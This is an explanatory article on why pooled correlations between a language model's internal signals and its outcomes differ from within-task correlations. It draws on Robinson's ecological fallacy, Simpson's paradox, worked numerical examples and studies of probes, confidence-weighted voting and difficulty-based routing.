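# Pooled and within-task correlation between a model's internal signals and its outcomes

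## Signals, outcomes and the two correlations

A language model computes its answers in layers, and researchers can record the intermediate numbers, called activations. Many studies reduce these activations, or the model's output probabilities, to a single number per answer (an internal signal) and correlate that number with how well the model did. When the data cover many tasks, this correlation can be computed in two ways. The pooled correlation uses all attempts at all tasks together and ignores which task each came from. The within-task correlation compares only attempts at the same task. The two can differ widely because some tasks are harder than others and the signal often varies between tasks too. The pooled correlation can therefore be high even when the signal doesn't predict which attempts at a given task will succeed.

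### What the researcher records

Suppose a researcher runs a model ten times on each of 200 mathematics problems, with some randomness in its word choice so that the ten solutions differ. Each problem is a task, and each run is an attempt. A task can also be a game environment, a whole benchmark or a language; it is whatever unit the comparison holds fixed. The researcher records one signal value and one outcome for each attempt. The outcome may be graded, such as a score out of 100, or binary (correct or incorrect).

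A task's difficulty is defined by the model's average outcome over repeated attempts, with a lower average meaning a more difficult task. If the model solves one problem in nine attempts out of ten and another in two out of ten, the averages are 0.9 and 0.2, and the second problem is more difficult for this model, even if people would find it easier. Both problems are mixed tasks, meaning that the model has at least one success and at least one failure on each. A problem that it solves ten times out of ten is not mixed, and if the outcome is binary, there are no differences in outcome to compare within that problem.

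The signal can be almost any computable quantity. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words or word fragments. It is 0 bits when one continuation is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Effective rank measures roughly how many independent directions a set of activations occupies. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether the final answer will be correct. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the products. For example, activations of 2 and −1 with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 give a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A probe doesn't necessarily measure the quality of an attempt. If hard problems look different from easy ones in the activations, it can predict many labels correctly from that difference alone.

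### Measuring the association

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all observations, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. Its denominator is the square root of the product of their sums of squared deviations. For signals 1, 2, 3 and outcomes 2, 4, 9, the numerator is 7 and the sums of squared deviations are 2 and 26, so the correlation is 7/√52, or about 0.97.

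Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. In the same example both quantities have ranks 1, 2, 3, so it equals 1: the order agrees perfectly even though the line is not quite straight. When no values tie, there is a shortcut,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an observation's two ranks and n is the number of observations.

For binary outcomes, researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A signal unrelated to the outcome gives about 0.5. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the success and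 the failure come from the same task.

### Fifteen attempts at three tasks

A small invented data set is enough to separate the two correlations. A model makes five attempts at each of three tasks. Every signal value in the second task exceeds every one in the first, every value in the third exceeds those in the second, and the same holds for the outcomes. The first task is therefore the most difficult and the third the easiest. Within each task, listing the attempts in order of their signal gives these ranks:

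| Task | Signal ranks in the task | Outcome ranks in the task | Squared differences | Sum | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 4, 9, 4, 0, 9 | 26 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 9, 4 | 22 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 | 9, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 16 | 0.2 |

For the first task the shortcut gives 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3, and the other two follow in the same way. The three values sum to −0.2, so the mean within-task Spearman is −0.2/3, or about −0.07. With only five attempts per task, chance alone often produces values of this size. A user who kept the attempt with the highest signal on each task would get outcome ranks of 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, slightly worse than the average rank of 3 from picking at random.

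Now rank all fifteen attempts together. The ranks in the second task go up by 5 and those in the third by 10, for signal and outcome alike:

| Task | Signal ranks among all 15 | Outcome ranks among all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7, 9, 10, 6, 8 |
| 3 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 14, 11, 12, 15, 13 |

Because both ranks of an attempt move by the same amount, no difference between them changes, and the squared differences still sum to 26 + 22 + 16 = 64. The pooled value is

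1 − (6 × 64)/(15 × 224) = 1 − 384/3360 = 0.89.

The squared rank differences sum to 64 in both correlations, but each compares that sum with a different baseline. Randomly shuffling the outcomes within three separate lists of five would give a sum of 60 on average, so 64 is about what we would expect if signal and outcome were unrelated within tasks. Randomly shuffling one list of fifteen would give 560 on average, so 64 looks like close agreement by comparison. That agreement comes entirely from the order of the tasks. Their average ranks are 3, 8 and 13 for both signal and outcome, so the between-task correlation, which compares task averages, is exactly 1.

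The same problem arises with a binary outcome. Suppose the seven best outcomes count as successes. The first task then has only failures and the third has only successes. Across all tasks, the signal is higher for the success in 52 of the 56 success-failure pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.93. Only the second task has both successes and failures. The signal is higher for the success in two of its six pairs, so the within-task AUROC is 0.33.

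### The same problem in older data

Statisticians knew about this effect by 1899. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since, and both men also studied situations in which inference from a correlation failed. One of Pearson's examples was a collection of skulls from the Paris catacombs. The data-set page *Correlations between length and breadth of skulls, by sex* reproduces his argument, from an 1899 paper with Alice Lee and Bramley-Moore, that a mixture of groups will show some correlation between two traits even if no group shows any by itself. If male skulls are on average both longer and broader than female ones, a long skull in the mixed collection is more likely to be male, and therefore more likely to be broad. Pearson called such a correlation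 spurious and recognized that it was hard to rule out, because a researcher can almost never guarantee that a population is homogeneous.

Half a century later, the question came up in a different form in sociology, where researchers often had percentages for districts or states but no records of individual people. They correlated the percentages and drew conclusions about individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, checked this practice against the 1930 United States census, which let him calculate both the correlation between group figures, which he called the "ecological correlation", and the correlation between persons, which he called the "individual correlation".

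| Correlation with illiteracy | Across nine census divisions | Across states | Across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | −0.619 | −0.526 | +0.118 |
| Being Black | +0.946 | +0.773 | +0.203 |

States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet by Robinson's counts 9.9 per cent of immigrants aged ten and over were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. They corrected the state-level correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still opposite in sign to the individual-level correlation.) Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages is called the ecological fallacy, a name Hanan Selvin introduced in 1958. It would be the same mistake to conclude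 from the perfect line through the three task averages in the running example that higher-signal attempts at a task do better.

The correlations for race and illiteracy have the same sign but differ greatly in size. The coarser grouping gave the larger coefficient for both pairs of variables, so the result also depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Researchers face a similar choice when they evaluate models, and a correlation across five benchmarks may not resemble one across the thousand problems in them.

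Robinson's ecological correlation corresponds to the between-task correlation, and his individual correlation to the pooled one, since it covers all persons regardless of where they lived. His main comparison is therefore between those two, but his census counts also allow a partial comparison of pooled and within-task values. In the four divisions whose tables he printed (New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific), the correlation between race and illiteracy among persons comes to at most 0.04, against 0.203 for the whole country. In the other five divisions combined, which include the South, it is about 0.27, so the national figure describes neither group of divisions well.

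Pooling can hide an association as well as create one, so a correlation can be larger within relatively homogeneous subgroups than in the population at large. Robinson also claimed that this is certainly not the case, but his own figures for foreign birth are a counterexample. The relation is negative between regions and still positive over all persons, so the relation within regions must be more strongly positive than the overall one.

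### Inflated, vanished and reversed

Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, built an artificial case in which an association disappears. In one version 52 patients, male and female, either receive a treatment or do not:

| | Untreated patients who survived | Treated patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Females | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
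| Both | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Treated patients survived more often than untreated ones among both males and females, with the same odds ratio in each sex, but the combined table shows no difference. Females survived less often and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones, so a larger share of the treated group had a poor prognosis. Simpson also applied the same counts to a pack of 52 playing cards that a baby had dirtied, with colour in place of survival, court or plain in place of treatment, and dirty or clean in place of sex. In that case he judged the combined table to be the sensible one. Which table to use therefore depends on how the groups came about, not just on the counts.

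Simpson also worked out when two such tables can be merged without changing the strength of the association. If both tables have the same odds ratio, the combined table keeps it only if the grouping is unrelated to one of the two attributes once the other is held fixed. The running example fails this condition badly because the task is related to both the level of the signal and the level of the outcome. Associations can also cancel out when groups are combined. In an example Simpson took from the statistician Maurice Kendall, two attributes occur together in one group and exclude each other in the other, but look independent overall.

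Strictly, "Simpson's paradox" means only a reversal, in which every group shows an association in one direction and the combined data show the opposite, though writers often use the term for all of these cases. Simpson's own tables are not a reversal, and neither is the running example, where the within-task correlations are small and differ in sign, and pooling inflates a relation that is close to zero. The example becomes a reversal if the three tasks stay where they are but the outcomes within each task run exactly opposite to the signal, as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each within-task Spearman correlation is then −1, but the squared rank differences sum to 120, so the pooled correlation is 1 − 720/3360, or 0.79.

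That is also the lowest pooled value these three tasks can give, because no arrangement within a task can produce larger differences in rank, so the pooled correlation stays between 0.79 and 1 whatever the signal does within the tasks. In practice, with the inflated correlation, choosing the attempt with the highest signal is about as good as choosing at random, whereas with the reversal the same rule selects the worst attempt at every task. When pooling hides an association, the likely error is to discard a signal that would have helped.

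## How task differences enter a pooled correlation

Real tasks usually overlap, unlike those in the example of fifteen attempts, and the effect of pooling then depends on how much of the variation in the signal and in the outcome lies between tasks. An exact formula gives this effect for Pearson's correlation. Spearman's correlation follows the same formula exactly in simple cases and approximately in others. The effect on the AUROC has to be worked out separately, by counting pairs.

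### Splitting Pearson's correlation

An attempt's signal x can differ from the overall average x̄ because its task has an unusual average, because the attempt is unusual for its task, or both:

x − x̄ = (x̄_task − x̄) + (x − x̄_task).

The outcome y splits in the same way. The covariance of x and y is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) over all attempts, and multiplying out the two splits gives four products. Two of these combine a task-level difference with an attempt-level one. They cancel when we add up the attempts at a task, because the task-level difference is the same for all of them and their deviations from their own average sum to zero. The other two products give the law of total covariance:

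pooled covariance = covariance of the task averages + average covariance within tasks,

where each task counts in proportion to its number of attempts. Replacing y with x gives the same split for the variance. The between-task share of the signal, written η_x² (eta squared), is the variance of the task averages divided by the total variance. The remaining share, 1 − η_x², lies within tasks, and η_y² is the between-task share of the outcome.

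A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If the signal has standard deviation s_x over all attempts, its task averages have standard deviation η_x s_x, and the deviations within tasks have √(1 − η_x²) s_x. Substituting these and the matching terms for the outcome, then dividing by s_x s_y, gives

r_pooled = η_x η_y r_between + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)) r_within.

r_within is the correlation between the signal's and the outcome's deviations from their task averages, computed over all tasks together. It equals the average of the per-task correlations if the number of attempts, the spread of the signal and the spread of the outcome are each the same across tasks. Otherwise, tasks with more attempts or more spread get more weight.

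Robinson used this identity in 1950, rearranged to give the ecological correlation. He described the within-area term as an average weighted by population, which in general is exact only if the spreads are also equal. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) derives the population version for clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. The derivation assumes that cluster averages are independent of the deviations and that every cluster has the same covariance matrix. The identity holds arithmetically for any given data set without these assumptions, but if covariance matrices differ between tasks, r_within may not describe any individual task well.

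Suppose that 70 per cent of the signal's variance and 50 per cent of the outcome's lie between tasks, that the task averages correlate at 0.8, and that signal and outcome are unrelated within tasks. Then

r_pooled = √(0.7 × 0.5) × 0.8 + √(0.3 × 0.5) × 0 = 0.592 × 0.8 = 0.47.

The same 0.47 would result from a between-task correlation of 0.3 and a within-task correlation of 0.76, which would make the signal very useful for choosing among attempts. With these shares, a pooled correlation of 0.47 is compatible with any within-task correlation from about −0.3 to 1. To recover the within-task correlation, the researcher therefore needs the between-task correlation as well as the two between-task shares.

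The two terms can also cancel. If both shares are 0.5, each correlation has a weight of 0.5, so a between-task correlation of −0.6 and a within-task correlation of +0.6 give

r_pooled = 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.

The between-task and within-task correlations would offset each other if the signal were higher on difficult tasks but also higher in the better attempts at any one task. Tu and colleagues simulate a similar case with the signs reversed, in which a between-cluster correlation of 0.80 and a within-cluster correlation of −0.70 combine to give a pooled correlation of 0.05.

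A question-only baseline uses only the task, so it gives the same value to every attempt at that task. Its between-task share is 1, the within-task term disappears, and the pooled correlation is η_y r_between. If half of the outcome's variance lies between tasks, this baseline can reach a pooled correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, without distinguishing any two attempts at the same task. At the other extreme, a signal with the same average on every task has a pooled correlation of √(1 − η_y²) r_within. For the same outcome, a within-task correlation of 0.6 gives a pooled correlation of only 0.42, because differences in task difficulty add variation to the outcome that the signal does not capture.

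All of these quantities except the pooled correlation depend on what counts as a task. Robinson used the identity to explain why he found larger ecological correlations with larger areas. Merging areas makes each one more mixed, which raises the correlation within areas and so lowers the ecological correlation. It also reduces the between-area shares, which raises the ecological correlation, and he judged this second effect to be stronger. Similarly, when a researcher sorts a thousand problems into five benchmarks and treats each benchmark as a task, the pooled correlation stays the same, but differences in difficulty between problems in the same benchmark move from the between-task term to the within-task term. A correlation within benchmarks can therefore still come largely from differences in difficulty between problems.

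The shares are also harder to interpret when there are few attempts per task. Even if the tasks do not differ, their averages will differ by chance, and the expected between-task share for T tasks and N attempts in total is (T − 1)/(N − 1). For 200 tasks with two attempts each, this is 199/399, or about half. A large share from two attempts per task is therefore weak evidence that the tasks differ. The between-task correlation has a related problem, because averages of a few attempts still reflect some of the within-task association. In simulations by Tu and colleagues, estimates of the between-cluster correlation were most biased when the between-cluster and within-cluster correlations were strong and had opposite signs. For the estimate based on cluster medians, the bias shrank as cluster size increased.

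### Ranking all attempts together

Pearson's correlation depends on the scale of measurement. Tu and colleagues analysed repeated counts of two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8, in 325 women with HIV. The Pearson correlation within women was 0.40 on the original scale and 0.54 after they took logarithms. Spearman's correlation would not change, because an increasing transformation such as the logarithm leaves the ranks unchanged, but using it does not remove differences between tasks.

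The simplest case to work out has T tasks with n attempts each, so N = Tn attempts in total, and no tied values. The tasks' ranges do not overlap on either variable, and the tasks come in the same order on both. Let ρ_i be Spearman's correlation within task i. By the shortcut formula, the squared rank differences within that task sum to

(1 − ρ_i) n(n² − 1)/6.

As in the running example, ranking all attempts together moves both ranks of an attempt by the same amount, so these sums do not change. Adding up the tasks therefore gives a total of (1 − ρ̄) N(n² − 1)/6, where ρ̄ is the mean within-task Spearman. Putting this total into the shortcut for all N attempts gives

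ρ_pooled = 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1)) = 1 − (1 − ρ̄)(n² − 1)/(N² − 1).

In the running example, n = 5, N = 15 and ρ̄ = −0.2/3, so the formula gives 1 − 1.067 × 24/224, or 0.89, as before. With ten tasks of five attempts and no association within tasks, it gives 1 − 24/2499, or 0.99. The next table shows how the within-task correlation can change the pooled correlation less and less as the number of tasks grows.

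| Tasks of five attempts | Pooled value if ρ̄ = −1 | Pooled value if ρ̄ = 0 | Pooled value if ρ̄ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Running more attempts per task would not help much, because for large n the formula is close to 1 − (1 − ρ̄)/T², which does not depend on the number of attempts. With ten tasks, even a signal that ranked the attempts within every task in exactly the wrong order would have a pooled Spearman correlation of about 0.98.

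This closed form is a special case of the identity for Pearson's correlation, applied to ranks. When the tasks do not overlap, the between-task share of the rank variance is 1 − (n² − 1)/(N² − 1) for both the signal and the outcome, and the between-task correlation is 1. In the running example the share is 0.893, so the pooled correlation is 0.893 × 1 + 0.107 × (−0.067), which is again about 0.89.

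Ranking all attempts together removes units and extreme values, but it does not put tasks on a common footing. It applies a single increasing transformation to the whole list, so an attempt with a higher signal than another still has a higher rank, even if the two belong to different tasks. The ranks therefore preserve the order of the tasks but not the size of the gaps between them. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) make the same point about AUROC in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, where they explain that a common strictly increasing transformation of a score cannot change the pooled ordering, whereas a separate transformation for each group can. Ranking attempts within each task applies a separate transformation to each task. Every task then has the ranks 1 to n and the same average rank, so the between-task share is zero.

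Ranking the signals from all tasks together can even increase the share of variance that lies between tasks. Suppose one task has signals of −100, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has 5, 6, 7, 8 and 109. The two extreme values create so much variation within the tasks that only 23 per cent of the variance lies between tasks. After joint ranking, the first task has ranks 1 to 5 and the second has ranks 6 to 10, and the between-task share rises to 76 per cent.

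When tasks overlap, no equally simple formula links the usual Spearman correlations exactly. Tu and colleagues show that the total rank correlation is approximately

γ_total ≈ √(I_x I_y) γ_between + √((1 − I_x)(1 − I_y)) γ_within,

for large clusters. Here γ_between compares cluster medians, and I_x and I_y are rank intraclass correlations, which measure how similar the ranks of two observations from the same cluster are and take the place of the between-task shares. The formula is approximate because the exact version of the split uses averages and covariances of the pooled ranks, and these are not quite the same as correlations between medians or between ranks within clusters. Their simulations suggest that the substitution generally works well.

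In the HIV data, the intraclass correlations were 0.77 for CD4 and 0.76 for CD8. The correlation between the two counts was 0.24 between women and 0.53 within women. The formula adds a between-women term of 0.18 to a within-women term of 0.12, which gives about 0.31 (summed before rounding), close to the total correlation of 0.29 that Tu and colleagues estimated directly. Someone who saw only the total correlation would underestimate how closely the two counts move together in the same woman.

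The opposite happened in their second data set, of 1,073 couples living with HIV at 24 clinical sites in Mozambique. The total correlations between partners' scores for depressive symptoms, HIV knowledge and stigma were 0.70 to 0.77, but the within-site correlations were only 0.43 to 0.52, because the site medians were almost perfectly correlated. The sites hardly differed in adherence to treatment, with intraclass correlations of 0.06 and 0.07, so the total correlation of 0.47 was nearly the same as the within-site correlation of 0.46.

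### Counting success-failure pairs

For a binary outcome, every success-failure pair that the AUROC counts comes either from a single task or from two different tasks. If λ is the share of pairs from a single task, then

AUROC_pooled = λ AUROC_within + (1 − λ) AUROC_between,

where the last term is the AUROC computed only from pairs that span two tasks. If task i has S_i successes and F_i failures, it supplies S_i F_i same-task pairs, so

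λ = Σ S_i F_i / (Σ S_i × Σ F_i).

In the binary version of the running example, six of the 56 pairs came from the same task. The signal ordered the other 50 correctly, so the formula gives (6/56) × (2/6) + (50/56) × 1 = 0.93, as before.

The share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task, λ, is usually tiny. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and succeeds in five attempts at every task. The 500 successes and 500 failures form 250,000 pairs. Each task supplies 5 × 5 = 25 same-task pairs, or 2,500 in all, so λ is 1 per cent. If the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.5 to 1 while the ranking within cross-task pairs stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.005.

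Adding attempts would not change this. When every task has the same number of attempts, λ equals (1 − η_y²)/T, the outcome's within-task share divided by the number of tasks, so it cannot exceed 1/T. In Pearson's correlation, the weight of the within-task term depends instead on the two between-task shares and not directly on the number of tasks.

All the tasks in this example are equally difficult, so difficulty cannot raise the pooled AUROC, but differences in the signal between tasks can still make a good signal look poor. Suppose a signal ranks every success above every failure at the same task, but its values for different tasks lie in separate ranges. When a success at one task is compared with a failure at another, the attempt at the task with the higher range always scores higher, which is correct in exactly half of these comparisons. Within-task comparisons make up only 1% of the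 total, so the pooled AUROC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score of this kind for a proof. With K equally common groups and equal numbers of successes and failures, its AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), which is also 0.505 for 100 groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, note that inconsistent rankings between clusters can lower the overall AUC even when the AUC within each cluster is high.

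Now suppose the model succeeds on nine of ten attempts at each of 50 easy tasks and on one of ten at each of 50 hard tasks. A question-only baseline scores every attempt at an easy task 1 and every attempt at a hard task 0. Of the 250,000 pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 202,500 correctly, because the success is at an easy task and the failure at a hard one. It ranks 2,500 incorrectly and ties on the other 45,000. With each tie counted as half, its pooled AUROC is (202,500 + 22,500)/250,000 = 0.90, while its within-task AUROC is 0.5.

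*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same split for language models that attempt mathematics problems. A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so all its same-task pairs are ties and its within-task AUROC is exactly one half. If the model attempts each problem only once, there are no same-task pairs, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC consists entirely of comparisons between problems. The same is true of Pearson's correlation. With one attempt per task, each task's average is the value from that attempt, so both between-task shares are 1 and the within-task term has no weight.

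The cross-task term can contain information about attempts as well as about difficulty, because a signal that reflects attempt quality on the same scale for every task also helps to order attempts at different tasks. We cannot determine how much of each it contains from the pooled figure alone, so a small λ does not mean that difficulty accounts for the rest of the AUROC. Bulut similarly concludes that, in data with one attempt per problem, a high AUROC alone does not show that the signal contains information about the attempt.

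Estimating a task's difficulty from the model's other attempts at it creates a further problem, which Bulut also describes. If five of ten attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 4/9, because four of the other nine attempts succeeded, and each failure gets 5/9. Every failure therefore scores higher than every success at the same task, and the within-task AUROC is 0, where a true question-only baseline would have 0.5. In the example with 100 equally difficult tasks, every task produces these same two scores, so the pooled AUROC is also 0. Both AUROCs result from leaving out each attempt's own outcome and don't reflect anything else about the attempts.

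*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) splits the AUROC more finely, into one term for each combination of the success's group and the failure's group. The weights of the same-group terms add up to λ. In one example, a model was trained on criminal-justice records from the COMPAS data set, and a higher score should indicate a person who did not reoffend. The AUROC was 0.74 among Black people and 0.70 among white people. It was 0.60 when the person who did not reoffend was Black and the violent reoffender was white, and 0.81 when the person who did not reoffend was white and the violent reoffender was Black. The cross-task term in the simpler split averages over both directions, so it can hide a difference like this between two tasks.

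The split holds exactly only if the within-task AUROC weights each task by its number of success-failure pairs. Among tasks with ten attempts, one with five successes has 25 pairs, one with nine successes has 9, and one with only successes or only failures has none. Other weights measure slightly different things and can give quite different figures. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) tested a model that predicted mortality after brain injury for 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals. The concordance index, which extends the AUROC to survival times, was 0.80 overall. Its average within hospitals ranged from 0.75, with every hospital counted equally, to 0.84, with hospitals weighted by the precision of their estimates. Two hospitals dominated the pair-weighted average, one with 494 of the patients and another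 with 107 of the 553 deaths. Whether a within-task figure is above or below the pooled one may therefore depend partly on the choice of weights.

### A probe that outputs only task averages

Regression probes predict a graded outcome, and researchers usually judge them by R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the outcome's total sum of squared deviations from its average. Suppose a probe outputs the average outcome of the task for every attempt. Its errors are then exactly the outcome's deviations within tasks, and

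R² = 1 − (1 − η_y²) = η_y².

If 80 per cent of the outcome's variance lies between tasks, this probe has a pooled R² of 0.80, although it gives the same prediction for every attempt at a task. A small example compares it with a probe that has the opposite strength. The model makes three attempts at each of two tasks:

| Task | Actual scores | Probe that outputs task averages | Probe that sees only differences within tasks |
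|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 20, 20 | 40, 50, 60 |
| 2 | 70, 80, 90 | 80, 80, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |

The actual scores average 50, and their squared deviations from the average sum to 5,800. The first probe makes four errors of 10 points, so its squared errors sum to 400 and its R² is 0.93. The second probe is wrong by 30 points every time, so its squared errors sum to 5,400 and its R² is 0.07. Yet only the second probe's predictions could be used to pick the best attempt at either task.

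A probe can predict the task averages exactly and also account for a quarter of the variance within tasks. If 80 per cent of the variance in outcomes is between tasks, the probe's pooled R² is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85. This is only 0.05 higher than task averages alone would give, but that 0.05 reflects all of the probe's ability to distinguish attempts at the same task.

In practice a probe has to estimate the task averages, so its R² will usually be lower than η_y². If the test data contain new attempts at tasks from the training data, the probe can estimate these averages by identifying the task. For new tasks it has to infer difficulty from the activations, which is harder but still requires no information about how a particular attempt is going. Least-squares training encourages the probe to predict task averages, because it minimizes the same squared errors that determine R². In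 the small example, 5,400 of the 5,800 units of squared deviation lie between the two tasks, so a probe that can learn either the difference between tasks or the variation within them, but not both, reduces its training error far more by learning the difference between tasks.

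## Deciding which comparison a claim needs

A probe that has learned only the average outcome for each task cannot pick the best of ten solutions to one problem, but it may be enough to decide which problems to send to a larger model. A pooled correlation can therefore be adequate evidence for a claim about choosing problems but misleading for a claim about choosing solutions. Researchers do best to choose the comparison their claim needs before computing any correlations, because afterwards they may be tempted to keep whichever coefficient looks better.

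| Use or claim | What to compare | Outcome to use |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several attempts | Attempts at the same task | Result of each attempt |
| Detecting that an attempt is going wrong | Attempts at the same task | Result of each attempt |
| Forecasting which tasks the model will fail | Different tasks | The model's success rate on each task |
| Sending some tasks to a larger model | Different tasks | The larger model's gain in success rate on each task |
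| Raising an alarm at one threshold for all tasks | All attempts, in the mix of tasks expected in use | Result of each attempt |

### Choosing among attempts at one task

In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer wins. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) studies CISC, a version that gives more weight to more confident answers. Suppose six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the other four give the right one, and each vote is weighted in proportion to its confidence. If all ten attempts have a confidence of 0.3 because the question is hard, the wrong answer still wins by 1.8 to 1.2. If the right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.5, the right answer wins by 3.6 to 3.0. A confidence score that depends only on the question cannot change which answer wins, even if it accurately predicts which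 questions the model will get right.

The paper argues that the usual evaluations of confidence miss this because they compare answers to different questions. It proposes within-question discrimination, which, like the within-task AUROC, measures whether confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Discrimination rose smoothly with the gap in confidence between two answers, so large gaps were a better guide to which answer was correct than small ones.

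A claim that a signal tracks how an attempt is going needs a within-task comparison. Suppose a probe reads the model's activations halfway through a solution, and its score predicts failure. If the probe detects a mistake the model has just made, the score should differ between attempts at the same problem with and without the mistake. A difference in scores between problems could come from difficulty alone.

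### Forecasting failures and routing tasks

Forecasting which tasks a model will fail requires a comparison between tasks. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations recorded before the model began its answer. Such a probe is a question-only baseline, which is suitable here because they wanted to predict how often a model will solve each problem.

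Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) by sampling 50 answers per problem from the smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B. The Spearman correlation between actual success rates and those predicted from activations was 0.64 for two Qwen2.5-Math models. For GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. A baseline that used only the words in the problem reached 0.25 to 0.47, so the activations added information beyond the wording. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning makes it harder to predict from a model's activations how difficult it will find a problem. Part of the fall may come from the sampling, because five samples allow only six possible success rates, and more problems tie at five out of five as a model improves.

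They then used the probes to choose among five model configurations. For each problem, the router picks the configuration with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the predicted probability of success, c is the normalized cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92 per cent accuracy of the best configuration at about 70 per cent lower cost. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the router chose a small mathematics model that scored 94.5 per cent, against 94.4 per cent for a configuration that cost about seven times as much.

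A probe meant to forecast where a model will fail also has to be tested against that model's own success rate, because human difficulty can be much easier to predict. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained difficulty probes on 60 models. The best correlation was 0.88 for AMC problems, rated by human results, but only 0.58 for GSM8K problems, rated by language models' results. The two sets contain different problems, so this gap may not come from the source of the ratings. Lugoloobi and colleagues later tested both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems and found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

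Routing requires predicting whether a larger model will do better, not just whether the smaller one will fail, because both may fail on the same problems. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models on 200 problems in four bands of difficulty. The stronger model scored 33 percentage points higher on the hardest problems, 46 higher on the next band, 31 higher on the one after that, and 6 lower on the easiest. They therefore tried a rule that sends a problem to a stronger model only if the weaker model's answers to seven rewordings of it are moderately consistent. Across two weak models and two routing budgets, the rule beat the best alternative by 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points. On the 280 test problems, the smallest gain is less than one problem and the largest is about twelve.

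### One threshold for every task

An alarm that fires whenever a signal crosses a fixed value uses differences both within and between tasks. Take the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, with ten attempts at each and success rates of 90 and 10 per cent. An alarm that fires on every attempt at a hard task catches 450 of the 500 failures and raises only 50 false alarms. This alarm is good for deciding which answers a person should check, even though it cannot distinguish two attempts at the same task.

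But the alarm's performance depends on the mix of tasks. If users bring only hard tasks, it fires every time, and if they bring only easy ones, it never fires and misses every failure. The pooled figure therefore suits a single threshold only if the test data have roughly the same mix of tasks as actual use. Setting a separate threshold for each group of tasks changes the comparison again, because differences between the groups no longer decide which attempts raise an alarm. Bao and colleagues set their routing thresholds separately for each of four data sets, so their results do not show how well one common threshold would work.

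Their other results suggest why a common threshold could be a problem. They defined difficulty as the share of other language models that fail a problem, and correlated it with several signals from a single model:

| Signal | AMC problems, all | AMC problems, correct answers only | HARP problems, all | HARP problems, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
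| Semantic entropy (variety of answers in meaning) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

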